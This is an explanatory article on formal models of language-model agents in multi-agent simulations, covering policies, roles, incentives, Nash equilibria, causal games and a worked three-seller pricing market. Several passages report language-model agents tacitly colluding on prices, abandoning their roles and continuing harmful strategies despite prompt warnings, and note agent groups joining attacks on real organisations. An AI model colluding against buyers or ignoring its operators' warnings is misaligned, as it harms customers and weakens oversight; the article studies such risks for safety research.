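# Formal models of language-model agents in multi-agent simulation: policy, role, local observation and incentives

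## The four parts of a simulated agent

A multi-agent simulation is a computer program in which several AI agents act in a shared situation, such as a market or a warehouse, under rules that researchers have written. In many recent simulations, every agent is a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude. The program sends each model a text describing the situation, extracts an action from the reply, computes the combined effect of all the actions, and starts the next round. Researchers run these simulations to look for harms that arise between agents, such as sellers keeping prices high or workers all leaving the same dull task undone.

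*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) defines an AI agent as a system that interacts with an environment through observation and action, often to reach a set goal. A language model becomes an agent once the software around it supplies things like tools, a memory and a channel for messages. Researchers often write that such an agent "plans" or "pursues" something. Reid and colleagues note that these words are shorthand for outputs that would suggest planning if a person produced them, and do not imply a human-like mind.

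Each simulated agent has four parts. Its policy is the rule that picks its actions. Its role is its job in the group. Its local observation is the part of the situation it can see, including messages. Its incentives are the aim set by its instructions and the way its actions are scored. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that have explicit roles and act "according to their model policy given their local observations and incentives".

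### Three sellers

In one small simulation by Huang and colleagues, three sellers offer the same good, and each sale costs the seller 10. In each of ten rounds, all three post their prices at the same time, and each may add a short message for the others. The seller with the lowest price wins the sale and earns that price minus 10. Sellers that tie for the lowest price split this profit, and any seller with a higher price earns nothing.

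If three sellers post prices of 12, 13 and 15, the seller at 12 earns 2 and the others earn zero. If all three post 15, the difference between price and cost is 5 and each earns about 1.67.

All three agents here have the same role, "seller". Other simulations in the same study use planners, executors, verifiers and moderators, each with its own tasks. A role differs from a persona, so if the researchers add a paragraph that makes a seller patient and fond of long-term gains, they change its character but not its job.

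A seller's local observation consists of the prices and messages shared so far. It does not include the price a rival is about to post. If the researchers stopped delivering messages, each seller would observe less, but its role and incentives would not change.

The incentives have two parts, a payoff rule and a stated goal. Under the payoff rule, the seller with the lowest price wins the sale and makes a profit of that price minus 10. The stated goal is the instruction to maximise total profit over the ten rounds. The two agree in this market, but researchers could keep the payoff rule and instead tell a seller to win as many sales as it can. A seller that followed this instruction might post 10 every time and earn nothing.

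The last part is the policy, which turns everything a seller has seen and done into a probability for each price it could post. With a language model, the policy is the model together with its prompt, memory and sampling settings. In sampling, software draws the next word at random from the probabilities the model computes. The same seller in the same position may therefore post 12 in one run and 13 in the next, so researchers run each version of a simulation several times (five, for the sellers).

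The prompt is the text the model receives before it answers. For a simulated agent, it usually contains the rules, the role, the goal, some record of earlier rounds and a request for the next action. The game prompt in *Skill Issue* (2026), a study of whether models play equally well in different languages, first identifies the model as Player 0 in a ten-round game and then lists the points for each outcome. The model must answer with its choice in square brackets. In *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026), the model gets a new prompt every round with the payoff table, the chance that the game continues and up to ten of the latest rounds.

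The program then has to find an action in the model's reply, and sometimes there isn't one. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026), the program tries once more and, if that also fails, records the uncooperative move as the model's action. This keeps failed runs in the data, but a little of what looks like an agent's behaviour may be the researchers' default.

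The prompt also matters because it contains the model's only description of how profit works. The program computes a seller's profit in code, and when that profit rises, the model receives at most a line of text with the new total.

### Payoffs and equilibrium

A payoff is the number that the payoff rule gives an agent once everyone has acted. What makes payoffs interesting in a group is that each agent's number depends on the others' choices too. The standard small example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose, without knowing the other's choice, to cooperate or to defect. These are the points in *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, with the row player's first in each cell:

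| | Column player cooperates | Column player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row player cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Row player defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the column player cooperates, the row player gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If the column player defects, the row player gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. So the row player does better by defecting either way. This is true for any payoffs that follow the ordering in *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025): exploiting a cooperator gives the highest payoff, then mutual cooperation, then mutual defection, then cooperating with a defector. The column player is in the same position, so both defect and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both cooperated.

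Mutual defection is the Nash equilibrium of this game, meaning a set of choices from which no agent can gain by changing only its own choice. When both players defect, each gets 1, and a player who switches to cooperating drops to 0. When both cooperate, each gets 3, but a player who switches to defecting gets 5, so mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium. The other two outcomes are not equilibria either, because the player with 0 can gain a point by defecting. *Can LLMs effectively provide game-theoretic-based scenarios for cybersecurity?* (2025), which uses a version of the game with payoffs of 10, 6, 2 and 0, notes that mutual cooperation is still better for the pair. The equilibrium is the outcome that self-interested calculation leads to, and researchers compare behaviour with it, but it is not a forecast of what a language model will do.

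The three sellers face a similar trap. Suppose they can post only whole-number prices, and consider a single round. With everyone at 15, each earns 1.67, but a seller that drops to 14 wins the whole sale and earns 4. A seller can also gain by undercutting when everyone is at 14, 13 or 12, but not at 11, where each earns a third of a point and a cut to 10 would win the sale but earn nothing. All three at 11 is therefore a Nash equilibrium. All three at 10 is also one, since no seller can earn more than zero by changing its price alone. Competition should therefore push the price to cost or just above it.

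Huang and colleagues used a risk indicator, a measure chosen in advance to determine whether a run showed the harm. They counted a run as collusive if posted prices trended upwards over the ten rounds or if the winning price stayed at 15 or more.

Repetition complicates this because a seller that undercuts in round three may meet lower prices in round four, which can make a high price worth keeping. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* notes that the repeated prisoner's dilemma, too, has no clear strategy that is best whatever the other player does. Repetition therefore makes tacit collusion possible, in which sellers keep prices above the competitive level without any agreement to do so. Experiments are needed to show whether, and how often, language models do this.

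### Why the parts need separating

If the price in the three-seller market settles at 15, each seller has followed its instructions to make a profit, but buyers pay 50% more than the good costs. Checking whether each seller followed its instructions would not reveal this failure. Detecting it requires a system objective, which is a measure of how well the whole group does. Here, the objective might be a low price for buyers.

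Reid and colleagues argue that when a company runs several agents, the group may be unsafe even if each agent is safe. Huang and colleagues describe a version of this problem that doesn't involve greed, in which every agent is competent in its role but the group fails because no agent clarifies an unclear request or revises the plan.

In the past year, groups of agents have taken part in attacks on real organisations. Anderson (2026), in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, argues from these cases that many safety properties of single agents, such as being easy to monitor, don't carry over to groups. He also says that many details of the largest incident are still unclear and calls some of his claims speculative.

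If a group can fail while its members work as instructed, the repair has to target the part that caused the failure. A price of 15 might come from the payoff rule, and the market operator could then audit prices or fine sellers that keep them high. It might come from the messages, which let sellers gauge each other's intentions, and the easy repair is then to cut the channel. It could also come from a line in the prompt about patience, which somebody can delete. Or the model may have learned in training to price high under almost any prompt, and the operator then needs a different model. These repairs take very different amounts of effort, and one aimed at the wrong cause may do nothing.

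Huang and colleagues favour changing the rules over changing the instructions, because agents in their simulations often continued harmful strategies after warnings in the prompt. That advice is much stronger if incentives caused the harm. They say they identify causes by changing only features of the interaction, such as who can message whom or the size of a fee, while keeping roles, prompts and objectives fixed. But a seller reads about its payoffs in the prompt, so if the researchers change a fee and want the seller to know, they have to change the prompt too.

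### Failures sorted by incentives

Researchers use incentives to classify failures in groups of agents. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) sort failures by whether the agents have the same goals and whether anyone wants them to cooperate. In miscoordination, agents that share a goal fail to work together. In conflict, agents with different goals fail to cooperate where cooperation would help. In collusion, agents cooperate where they are supposed to compete, as in a market. *Institutional AI* (2026), a study of collusion between language models in simulated markets, adopts the three terms and calls them "incentive-grounded".

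Hammond and colleagues illustrate miscoordination with a traffic experiment. They trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on American driving rules, which have drivers pull over to the right for an ambulance, and another on Indian rules, which have them pull over to the left. Both had the goal of clearing the road. The pair failed in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, while copies without this training failed in 2 of 40. For conflict, they cite the GovSim benchmark, in which groups of language models share a resource such as a lake full of fish. The best of the 15 models tested, all from 2024 or earlier, prevented collapse of the resource in only 54% of cases. Their example of collusion comes from a real market and involves much simpler software. After German petrol stations adopted pricing algorithms, margins rose by 28% where two stations competed.

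Hammond and colleagues use "conflict" for any outcome, among agents with partly different goals, that could be made better for someone without making anyone else worse off. Mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma is an example. The sellers' payoffs have nearly the same structure, but in their case cooperation is the failure. If the sellers all charge 15, they achieve the cooperation that the prisoners didn't, but this is collusion, because the buyers pay the higher price. To tell which kind of failure a run shows, one has to know what the system's designers wanted as well as the payoff rule.

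The right fix depends on whether the failure is miscoordination, conflict or collusion. Agents with identical goals can often coordinate by having one announce what it will do and the rest adapt, since none of them gains by lying. Giving sellers the same channel may help them agree on a price. Hammond and colleagues expect better models to have less trouble with miscoordination, whereas conflict and collusion may get worse as models improve, because in those cases the agents' own objectives are at odds with the desired outcome.

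Still, classifying a failure by the agents' incentives does not establish its cause. The failure in the traffic experiment counts as miscoordination because both drivers had the same goal, but the researchers changed the models' training, so the cause was in the policy. Hammond and colleagues themselves acknowledge that some failures come from incompetence or vulnerability rather than from agents' goals. Reid and colleagues list six ways a group of agents can fail, including errors that spread from agent to agent and members that agree with each other too readily. Only one of the six, in which individually sensible objectives add up to a bad result, depends on incentives. Their list is for agents inside a single organisation, where rivalry is likely to be weaker than in an open market, so it probably understates how much incentives matter elsewhere.

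Incentives can also shape an agent before a simulation begins. Anderson suggests that training agents only to cooperate may leave them too ready to follow a group, while training them to compete may encourage exploitation. A seller that learned in training to go along with other agents would bring that habit, as part of its policy, into a market whose payoff rule does not reward it.

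## The formal model of a group of agents

Huang and colleagues define a group of agents as a tuple (an ordered list) of seven components. The table gives each component's symbol and what it stands for in the three-seller market.

| Symbol | Meaning | In the three-seller market |
|---|---|---|
| $\mathcal{N}$ | The agents | Sellers 1, 2 and 3 |
| $\mathcal{S}$ | The states the situation can be in | The round number and the prices posted so far |
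| $\mathcal{A}$ | The joint actions, each made up of one action per agent | Three prices, such as (12, 13, 15) |
| $\mathcal{T}$ | The probability of each next state, given the present state and the joint action | The program adds the new prices to the record and starts the next round, with probability 1 |
| $\mathcal{O}$ | What each agent can observe | The prices posted so far |
| $\mathcal{C}$ | The links: $\mathcal{C}(i,j,t)$ is 1 if agent $i$ can message agent $j$ at time $t$, and 0 if not | 1 for every pair of sellers in every round |
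| $\mathcal{U}$ | The utilities, one function $u_i$ per agent, which gives a number for each state and joint action | Each seller's profit |

If $p_i$ is the price that seller $i$ posts and $m$ is the number of sellers at the lowest price, the utility is

$$u_i = \begin{cases} (p_i - 10)/m & \text{if } p_i \text{ is the lowest price} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

This is the payoff rule in symbols, but the tuple has no symbol for the stated goal of maximising total profit. That goal is given in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before anything else. Huang and colleagues write this prompt as $p_i$ (not the price) and use it to encode the role and the objective, but they introduce it only when they describe how a run begins.

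### Policy, history and collusion

The policy of agent $i$ is a function $\pi_i : \mathcal{H}_i \to \Delta(\mathcal{A}_i)$. It takes the agent's history and returns a probability for each action open to that agent. The history lists the agent's observations $o$, the messages $m$ it has received and its own actions $a$, in order. After two rounds, for example, it is

$$h = (o_0, m_0, a_0, o_1, m_1, a_1, o_2)$$

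Suppose seller 1 posts 15 in the opening round and then sees that the others posted 14 and 15. If we ignore messages, its history is now a start signal, its own price of 15 and the observation (15, 14, 15). Given this history, its policy might assign a probability of 0.6 to posting 14 next, 0.3 to posting 13 and 0.1 to posting 15. The same policy could assign different probabilities after a different opening round.

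Because a policy responds to history, it can contain a threat. A seller could post a price of 15 for as long as everyone else does, and post 10 forever after anyone undercuts. Huang and colleagues use this to define collusion as a property of the sellers' policies taken together. The policies must earn the group more per round than competition would, and no seller can earn more by switching policies while the rest keep theirs.

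Both conditions are easy to work out here. The group's profit in a round is the lowest price minus 10, which is 1 when all three sellers charge the equilibrium price of 11 and 5 when they all charge 15. For the other condition, let $\gamma$ be the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a payoff for each round of delay. A seller that stays at 15 earns 5/3 every round, worth $\frac{5/3}{1-\gamma}$ in total. A seller that cuts to 14 earns 4 once and then nothing, if the others carry out the threat. Staying is at least as good when $\gamma$ is 7/12 or more, so the sellers don't need to be very patient.

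The experiment's risk indicator is looser than the definition because it uses only prices. A run can meet it without any evidence that the other sellers would have punished a price cut. The definition also assumes that play never ends, whereas the experiment's market closes after ten rounds.

### The system objective and the role map

Two more functions are separate from the seven components. The system objective, $U_{\text{sys}}$, assigns a number to each state and joint action, as a utility does. In the market, it could be the negative of the lowest price. When the sellers raise their prices from 11 to 15, each seller's utility rises from 0.33 to 1.67 and the system objective falls from −11 to −15.

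The role map $\rho$ assigns each agent a role, and each role $r$ has a set of permitted tasks, $\Omega_r$. A seller's permitted tasks are setting a price and sending a message.

The definition does not require the actions in $\mathcal{A}_i$ to match the agent's permitted tasks, so an agent may be able to do things that its role does not allow. Huang and colleagues seem to need this possibility because one of the risks they study is that agents abandon their roles when shared rewards and penalties for idling make other work attractive. Agents could not do this if their roles removed every other action.

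### Where the parts come from

Most elements of the tuple predate language models by decades. In *Stochastic Games*, Shapley (1953) introduced a game in which the players' choices determine both their payoffs and the probabilities of the next state. Solan and Vieille (2015), in *Stochastic games*, call it the first general dynamic model of a game. Shapley's version covered only two-player games in which one player's gain was the other's loss and play could end at any step, according to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics article *Stochastic game*. Fink later proved that equilibria also exist in games with many players whose interests need not be opposed, according to *On the complexity of computing Markov perfect equilibrium in general-sum stochastic games*.

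The state matters little in the three-seller market, since the payoffs follow the same formula whatever happened before. It matters more in another simulation by Huang and colleagues, where three agents queue for one processor. The state there includes the order of the queue and the number of cheap hours left, so one agent's choice changes what the others can afford later.

The partially observable stochastic game introduced local observation, with each player deciding from its own partial observations instead of the exact state. *Bridging the Gap between Partially Observable Stochastic Games and Sparse POMDP Methods* (2024) gives a version with a separate reward function for each player, a time limit and a probability for each starting state. In *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of that field, each player's policy takes a history of observations and actions, as in the tuple above.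 Huang and colleagues mainly add the message links, the system objective and the roles to this older model.

If all the players share one reward function, the model becomes a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP). *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, 2013; first appeared in 2000) defines the Dec-POMDP and gives the example of two robots that push a box together. Talking takes time away from pushing, so each robot must often act on its own sensors alone.

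Bernstein and colleagues prove that finding the best policies for such a group is far harder than for a single agent, even with only two agents and a fixed number of steps. No algorithm can do it in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. Their proof uses a puzzle in which the program picks two squares on a grid and shows one to each agent. Each agent names a tile for its square without seeing the other's square. If the squares are the same, the tiles must be identical, and if they are neighbours, the tiles must fit together. The agents can be sure to pass only if they have agreed beforehand on a consistent tiling of the whole grid. Because they share the same goal, the difficulty comes from local observation, not from conflicting incentives.

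The sellers do not fit this model, because each has its own profit. If the program instead paid every seller the whole group's profit, the lowest price minus 10, no seller would gain by undercutting, and the best plan would be for all to post the highest price allowed. Agents with a shared reward can still miscoordinate, but conflict and collusion both require agents whose payoffs can differ.

None of these models has roles. In a Dec-POMDP, a planner and an executor are simply two agents with different actions and observations. Roles come from separate research that describes a multi-agent system as an organisation, such as Ferber and Gutknecht's agent-group-role model and the Gaia method for designing such systems. *Norm-Governed Multi-Agent Decision-Making in Simulator-Coupled Environments* (Dong, 2025) draws on this research to model reinsurance, the insurance that insurers buy. Its agents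 have jobs such as pricing and checking capital, which the institution defines without reference to what each agent stands to gain.

A tuple that contains utilities and is paired with a role map combines game theory, which derives behaviour from payoffs, with organisational modelling, which starts from the agent's position. When an agent's payoffs and role favour different actions, the notation does not specify which the agent will follow. Some researchers argue that language models follow the role.

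### When the policy is a language model

In the older models, the policy $\pi_i$ is often something to solve for, and the utilities determine which policy is best. A language model already has a policy. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers set by training. These usually stay fixed during a run, so Akhbari (2026), in *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems*, describes the model inside such an agent as typically "frozen".

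With $p_i$ for the prompt again, the policy is

$$\pi_i(a \mid h) = \Pr[\text{the program reads action } a \text{ in the reply to } p_i \text{ and } h]$$

This probability depends on the model's weights, the sampling settings, the code that writes the history as text, and the code that looks for an action in the reply.

With the weights fixed, a seller can learn during a run only through its growing history. Huang and colleagues list in-context learning, in which a model responds to what has accumulated in its input, alongside fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as ways for an agent to update its policy. In their notation, however, only fine-tuning and reinforcement learning change the policy $\pi_i$, while in-context learning changes the history $h$. If three sellers raise their prices from 11 to 15 over ten rounds, the function from history to price does not change. Researchers could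 give the last round's text to a fresh copy of the model, with the same settings, and get the same probabilities.

This holds only for the history that reaches the model. A model's context, the text it can take in at once, is limited, and programs often cut or summarise earlier text. For example, the prompts in *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* include at most the last ten rounds. Two runs that differed only in earlier rounds would give the model the same prompt and so produce the same behaviour, even though the notation treats their histories as distinct.

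The bigger change is in how incentives reach the agent. In reinforcement learning, the training procedure uses the payoffs to adjust the weights, so the agent never needs a description of them. A language model with fixed weights can respond to payoffs only through text, either an explanation of the payoff rule in the prompt or results in its history. For example, a prompt might state that the model is a seller, that it should maximise its profit, that the lowest price wins, and that last round's prices were 15, 14 and 15. These statements correspond to the role, the stated goal, the payoff rule and the local observation, which the notation separates but the model receives as one string of text.

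Code and text can therefore disagree. If the program deducts a fee of 2 from every sale but the prompt does not mention it, a seller will act as before until lower profits appear in its history. If the prompt mentions a fee that the program never charges, the seller may still raise its price. The text can also vary while the payoff rule stays the same. "The lowest price wins the sale" and "a seller who is undercut gets nothing" could both describe the function $u_i$ above, but they give the model different input, and the tuple does not record this difference.

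Huang and colleagues ran the market with three sets of prompts. The basic set gave the rules and the goal, the second added advice to value long-term returns, and the third also gave the sellers a patient persona. All seven components of the tuple are the same in all three versions, so the tuple alone cannot be used to distinguish the experiments.

The model does not yet include the prompt, which can reasonably be treated either as part of the policy, along with the weights, or as the agent's first observation. Announcing a new fee in the prompt therefore changes the policy or the observation as well as $u_i$, which makes it harder to vary the incentives alone.

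### Norms on joint actions

Dong's reinsurance model, the Reinsurance Constrained Multi-Agent Simulation Process (R-CMASP), addresses the text problem more directly than the tuple does. An agent's local history consists of its past actions, observations and incoming messages. In the software, this is the prompt history of a language model, including its calls to outside tools. The prompt specifies the policy, which is a decision rule.

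The main addition is a set of norms. Together with outside regulations, they define a set $\mathcal{F}$ of allowed combinations of state and joint action, and the agents must stay inside it with probability 1:

$$\Pr[(s_t, \mathbf{a}_t) \in \mathcal{F} \text{ for all } t] = 1$$

In the seller market, a norm of this kind could require the lowest price to be no more than 13. It would allow prices of 12, 15 and 15 but forbid prices of 14, 15 and 15. Huang and colleagues also include optional norms, but theirs list the actions that one agent may take. A list that capped each seller's price at 13 would forbid prices of 12, 15 and 15 too, even though buyers can already get the good for 12. A fine for high prices would instead enter $u_i$, and the sellers could choose to pay it.

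A limit on the joint action needs something to enforce it. Dong shows that any set of policies can be made to comply by moving the probability of each forbidden combination of actions to the nearest allowed one. But the sellers post their prices at the same time, and none of them can tell whether its own price of 14 will break the rule, so an outside process has to check all three prices before they take effect.

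In the reinsurance system, other language-model agents do much of the enforcement. A pricing agent proposes contract terms, a capital agent objects if the insurer would have too little money in reserve, and the pricing agent revises its offer. The guarantee therefore depends on how reliably these agents enforce it. The formal model seems to allow for failures, because its reward includes a penalty for breaking norms, which would never apply if the constraint always held.

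Dong tested the system on 500 synthetic contracts. Disabling the governance and human-oversight agents raised the error rate in reading contract clauses from 0.10 to 0.16, slightly worse than the 0.14 of a single language model working alone. This is evidence that the supervising agents helped, but weaker evidence about the norms, since the comparison removed agents and left the rules in place.

In R-CMASP, the whole group shares one reward, which has several parts, such as capital efficiency and consistency between agents. This makes the model close to a Dec-POMDP with norms added. Because there is no separate $u_i$ for each agent, the model cannot describe sellers who compete for the same customer.

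### Agents that join during a run

Another limit of the tuple is that the set of agents $\mathcal{N}$ is fixed. The message links can change over time, since $\mathcal{C}$ depends on $t$, but no agent can join or leave. This restriction comes from the older models. Akhbari drops it in a vocabulary, published in July 2026, for groups of agents that do research. The SPAWN operation adds an agent with a given role, and KILL removes one. The record of a run lists which agents exist at each step.

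If a fourth seller joined the market in round six, a tie at 15 would pay each seller 1.25 instead of 1.67, so each would have a stronger incentive to cut to 14 and earn 4. The older models can imitate this by including a dormant fourth seller from the start. But that requires a list of every agent that might ever appear, which is awkward when a language model can write the instructions for a new agent halfway through a run. AIRA₂, one of ten research systems that Akhbari describes, creates a worker for each attempt at a problem and removes it once it submits a solution.

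The vocabulary also separates permission from role. A function $\alpha$ lists the operations that each agent may carry out, and the agent can perform no others. In Glia, a system that designs software for running language models, a researcher writes code and runs simulations while a supervisor comments on the results. The supervisor has no permitted operations, so it cannot take over the researcher's job even if it proposes to in its text output. Permissions can change during a run, though they do not in any of the ten systems.

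Akhbari distinguishes the model's weights, private memory and role in each agent. With this distinction, we can describe two sellers as having the same weights but different memories, for instance. The policy $\pi_i$ combines the effects of all three in one function. The distinction is less helpful for roles, because a role here can consist of a prompt, a persona or a level of permissions, and researchers studying personas have to separate these themselves.

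The vocabulary has an evaluator, which scores the run as a whole, instead of utilities. Akhbari distinguishes this score from the true quality of the work, which in practice nobody can compute, and warns that the more attempts a system ranks, the more likely it is that the top one ranks first because of an error in the score. Huang and colleagues' system objective does not distinguish what the designers want from what their program measures.

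Akhbari intends the vocabulary for experiments that change one component and hold the rest fixed, and asks researchers to state which component they changed. An experiment on incentives needs symbols for both the prompt an agent starts with and what that agent earns. The vocabulary has a symbol for the prompt, which the seven-part tuple lacks, but none for an individual agent's earnings.

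## What it means in theory to change only the incentives

Neither the seven-part tuple nor Akhbari's vocabulary has a link from payoffs to policies, so neither can represent what should happen when researchers change only a payoff rule. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) introduced causal games, which include such a link.

A causal game is a diagram of variables joined by arrows, where an arrow means that one variable directly affects another. Circles are chance nodes, whose values are random with known probabilities. Diamonds are utility nodes, which hold the payoffs. Squares are decision nodes, which have no probabilities until an agent chooses a decision rule for them. An agent's policy is the collection of its decision rules.

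The standard example is a job market. A worker is hard-working or lazy, with equal probability, and decides whether to go to university. A firm's automated hiring system observes the worker's education but not their temperament, and decides whether to offer a job. The job is worth 5 to the worker, while going to university lowers a hard-working worker's payoff by 1 and a lazy worker's by 2. The firm gains 3 by hiring a hard-working worker, loses 2 by hiring a lazy one and loses 1 by rejecting a hard-working one. The diagram shows temperament as a chance node, and education and the job offer as decision nodes. It represents local observation by omitting an arrow from temperament to the job offer.

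One round of the three-seller market has three decision nodes (the prices) and three utility nodes (the profits). Each price has an arrow to each profit, because all three prices determine who wins the sale. There is no chance node, since the posted prices fully determine the profits.

To ask about a change in incentives, one needs a second layer of nodes. Each node in the diagram gets a new parent that determines how it takes its value. For seller 1's profit $U_1$, the parent $\Theta_{U_1}$ is the payoff formula. For its price $D_1$, the parent $\Pi_{D_1}$ is its decision rule. A seller that maximises profit chooses its decision rule in light of the payoff formula, so an arrow joins the two:

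$$\Theta_{U_1} \to \Pi_{D_1} \to D_1 \to U_1$$

In these terms, changing only the incentives means replacing only $\Theta_{U_1}$. Seller 1's decision rule may then change, but only in response. The other sellers' decision rules also have arrows into $\Pi_{D_1}$, but their payoff formulas do not, so if the operator fines seller 2 alone, the fine can affect seller 1's pricing only by changing how seller 2 prices.

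The researcher has to assume how each agent responds, because the arrow does not determine this. The usual assumption is that each agent plays a best response, a rule that maximises its expected payoff given everyone else's rules. The possible outcomes are then the Nash equilibria. A game can have several, so the model may allow more than one price. In one round with whole-number prices, the equilibrium price is 10 or 11. If the operator charges a fee of 2 on each sale, and the sellers know this, it becomes 12 or 13.

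### Changes that agents know about

Because the sellers know about the change in incentives before they choose their policies, it is a pre-policy intervention. Hammond and colleagues distinguish this from a post-policy intervention, which comes too late for agents to adapt.

In one equilibrium of the job market, every worker goes to university and the hiring system accepts only graduates. A worker's expected payoff is then 3.5, the value of the job minus the average cost of university. Now suppose a lottery gives each worker a one-half chance of going to university. If the lottery surprises the firm, the hiring system still accepts only graduates. Half the workers pay for university and get the job, the other half get nothing, and the expected payoff falls to 1.75. If the firm knows about the lottery before it sets its hiring rule, it has no reason to prefer graduates. Hiring a random worker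 gains the firm 0.5 on average and rejecting one loses 0.5, so it offers everyone a job, and the worker's expected payoff rises to 4.25.

The fee of 2 works similarly for the sellers. If they know about it, the price should rise to 12 or 13; otherwise, three sellers charging 11 keep that price and share a loss of 1.

Some sellers may know about the fee while others don't. If only seller 1 knows, its best response to rivals pricing at 11 is to price higher and give up the sale, which leaves the other two to share the loss. Earlier work on causal games treated each change as visible either to every agent or to none. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge, 2024) extends the theory to changes that only some agents can see. It proves that any intervention can be built from four operations: fixing a variable, fixing the mechanism behind it, adding a variable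 and removing one.

Researchers who want to know whether incentives cause collusion are usually asking about a pre-policy intervention. They want to see how sellers price under a new payoff rule that the sellers know about. In a causal game, agents are normally assumed to know the game's formulas, but in a simulation with language models, someone has to give the agents this knowledge.

### Language models as agents

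The link from payoffs to policy can also be used to test whether a system is an agent. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents roughly as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions influenced the world differently.

The simplest example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It can step left or right, but the floor is icy, and a quarter of the time it slips the wrong way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. If someone changes this so that the cheese is usually on the left, and the mouse can learn this over repeated trials, it will start to step left. The mouse is an agent because it adapts in this way. A thermostat is not an agent, because if someone rewires the heater to cool the room, the thermostat switches it on and off as before. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring, so the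 thermostat together with its design process counts as an agent.

Kenton and colleagues apply the same reasoning to reinforcement learning. Training in a different environment would have produced a different policy, so the training process is an agent. The finished policy generally isn't, because it no longer adapts.

A language model with fixed weights resembles this finished policy, except that it can read a description of its payoffs. Humans pass the test because they usually adapt once somebody tells them about a change, which is easy to do in natural language. One can tell a language model in the same way, although a given model may respond to some descriptions and not to others.

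Whether the model then passes depends on whether the prompt counts as part of its policy or as an observation. If the prompt is part of the policy, a new description of the payoffs produces a new policy, but whoever edited the prompt made the change. If the prompt is an observation, the new description changes only the output. Either way, the arrow from $\Theta_{U_1}$ to $\Pi_{D_1}$ exists in a simulation only if the prompt or the history contains information about the payoffs.

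### Three ways to change an incentive

Researchers can therefore change a seller's incentives in three places: the code that scores its actions, the description of the scoring in its prompt, and its stated goal. The fee of 2 shows how the first two differ. Suppose a seller wins a sale at 13 without a tie.

| Version | Profit according to the prompt | Profit the program records |
|---|---|---|
| No fee | 3 | 3 |
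| Fee in the code only | 3 | 1 |
| Fee in the prompt only | 1 | 3 |
| Fee in both | 1 | 1 |

If the fee appears only in the code, a seller can't respond to it until its profits appear in the history. Any difference in average opening price from the version without a fee must therefore come from random sampling or a software bug.

If the history lists only the posted prices, the sellers could play a thousand rounds without getting this feedback. If it also lists each seller's own profit, the winner at 13 sees a profit of 1 where the formula in its prompt gives 3. The two losers see zero, as they would without the fee. In a ten-round market, a seller that rarely wins therefore has little evidence of the fee.

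More feedback can be enough for an agent to learn which prices are profitable. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025) built pricing agents from an open-source reasoning model and did not tell them how demand depends on price. The agents saw their own prices, sales and profits for up to the last 100 rounds. In a preliminary test with no competitor, an agent tried different prices and ended within 1% of the most profitable one. This is easier than pricing against competitors, whose changing prices also affect the agent's profit.

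If the fee appears only in the prompt, the payoff rule stays the same. The seller has a false belief about that rule, in the loose sense that its replies depend on false information. In a causal game, this is an intervention on the decision rule and leaves $\Theta_{U_1}$ unchanged. Over successive rounds, the history shows repeated profits of 3, while the stated formula gives 1. Theory does not determine whether a model will then follow the formula or the recorded profits.

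The most common design presumably changes both the prompt and the scoring code, so that the prompt stays accurate. But in the opening round, a seller with the fee in both places has the same input as a seller with the fee only in the prompt. Its probabilities are therefore the same, and the whole effect on its opening price comes from the text. In a one-round game, the scoring code has no influence on behaviour, so an experiment that compares payoff tables measures how a model responds to descriptions of payoffs. This may still be what a researcher wants to know, since an operator who deploys such a model would probably also describe the payoffs to it.

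Changing the stated goal does not change the code or its description. If a seller follows an instruction to win as many sales as it can, its utility is the number of sales, even though the payoff formula still gives a profit of 3 for a sale at 13.

Kenton and colleagues provide a way to find out which quantity a seller's behaviour tracks. They distinguish variables that an agent values for their own sake from those that matter only because of what they lead to. The test is to cut a variable off from its consequences, let the agent know, and check whether the agent still adapts when the causes of that variable change. For example, winning a sale normally leads to profit. Researchers could tell the sellers that everyone now earns a flat 1 per round, whoever wins, and then change the rule so that the second-lowest price gets the sale. A seller that values sales for their own sake would have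 a reason to change its price, but one that values only profit would not.

The same test would show whether a seller told to maximise profit does so, or whether it undercuts rivals because sellers in its training text usually do. The test requires reliable responses, though, because a model that changes its price whenever its prompt is reworded would look as if it valued sales.

### How patient colluding sellers must be

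If agents respond to payoffs as game theory assumes, changing the payoff rule should have predictable effects, for example on collusion under the threat of a permanent price war.

Consider two sellers that each earn 12 per round when both keep their prices high and 10 when both price competitively. A seller that undercuts a high-priced rival earns 15 in that round, after which both price competitively forever. With discount factor $\gamma$, keeping to the high price is worth $\frac{12}{1-\gamma}$ in total, and undercutting is worth $15 + \frac{10\gamma}{1-\gamma}$. Writing $u_{\text{col}}$, $u_{\text{dev}}$ and $u_{\text{com}}$ for the collusive, deviation and competitive profits, the high price is at least as good when

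$$\frac{u_{\text{col}}}{1-\gamma} \;\ge\; u_{\text{dev}} + \frac{\gamma\, u_{\text{com}}}{1-\gamma}$$

Multiplying by $1-\gamma$ and rearranging gives

$$\gamma \;\ge\; \frac{u_{\text{dev}} - u_{\text{col}}}{u_{\text{dev}} - u_{\text{com}}} = \frac{15-12}{15-10} = 0.6$$

The numerator is what a seller gains in the round when it undercuts. The denominator is that gain plus what the seller loses in each later round.

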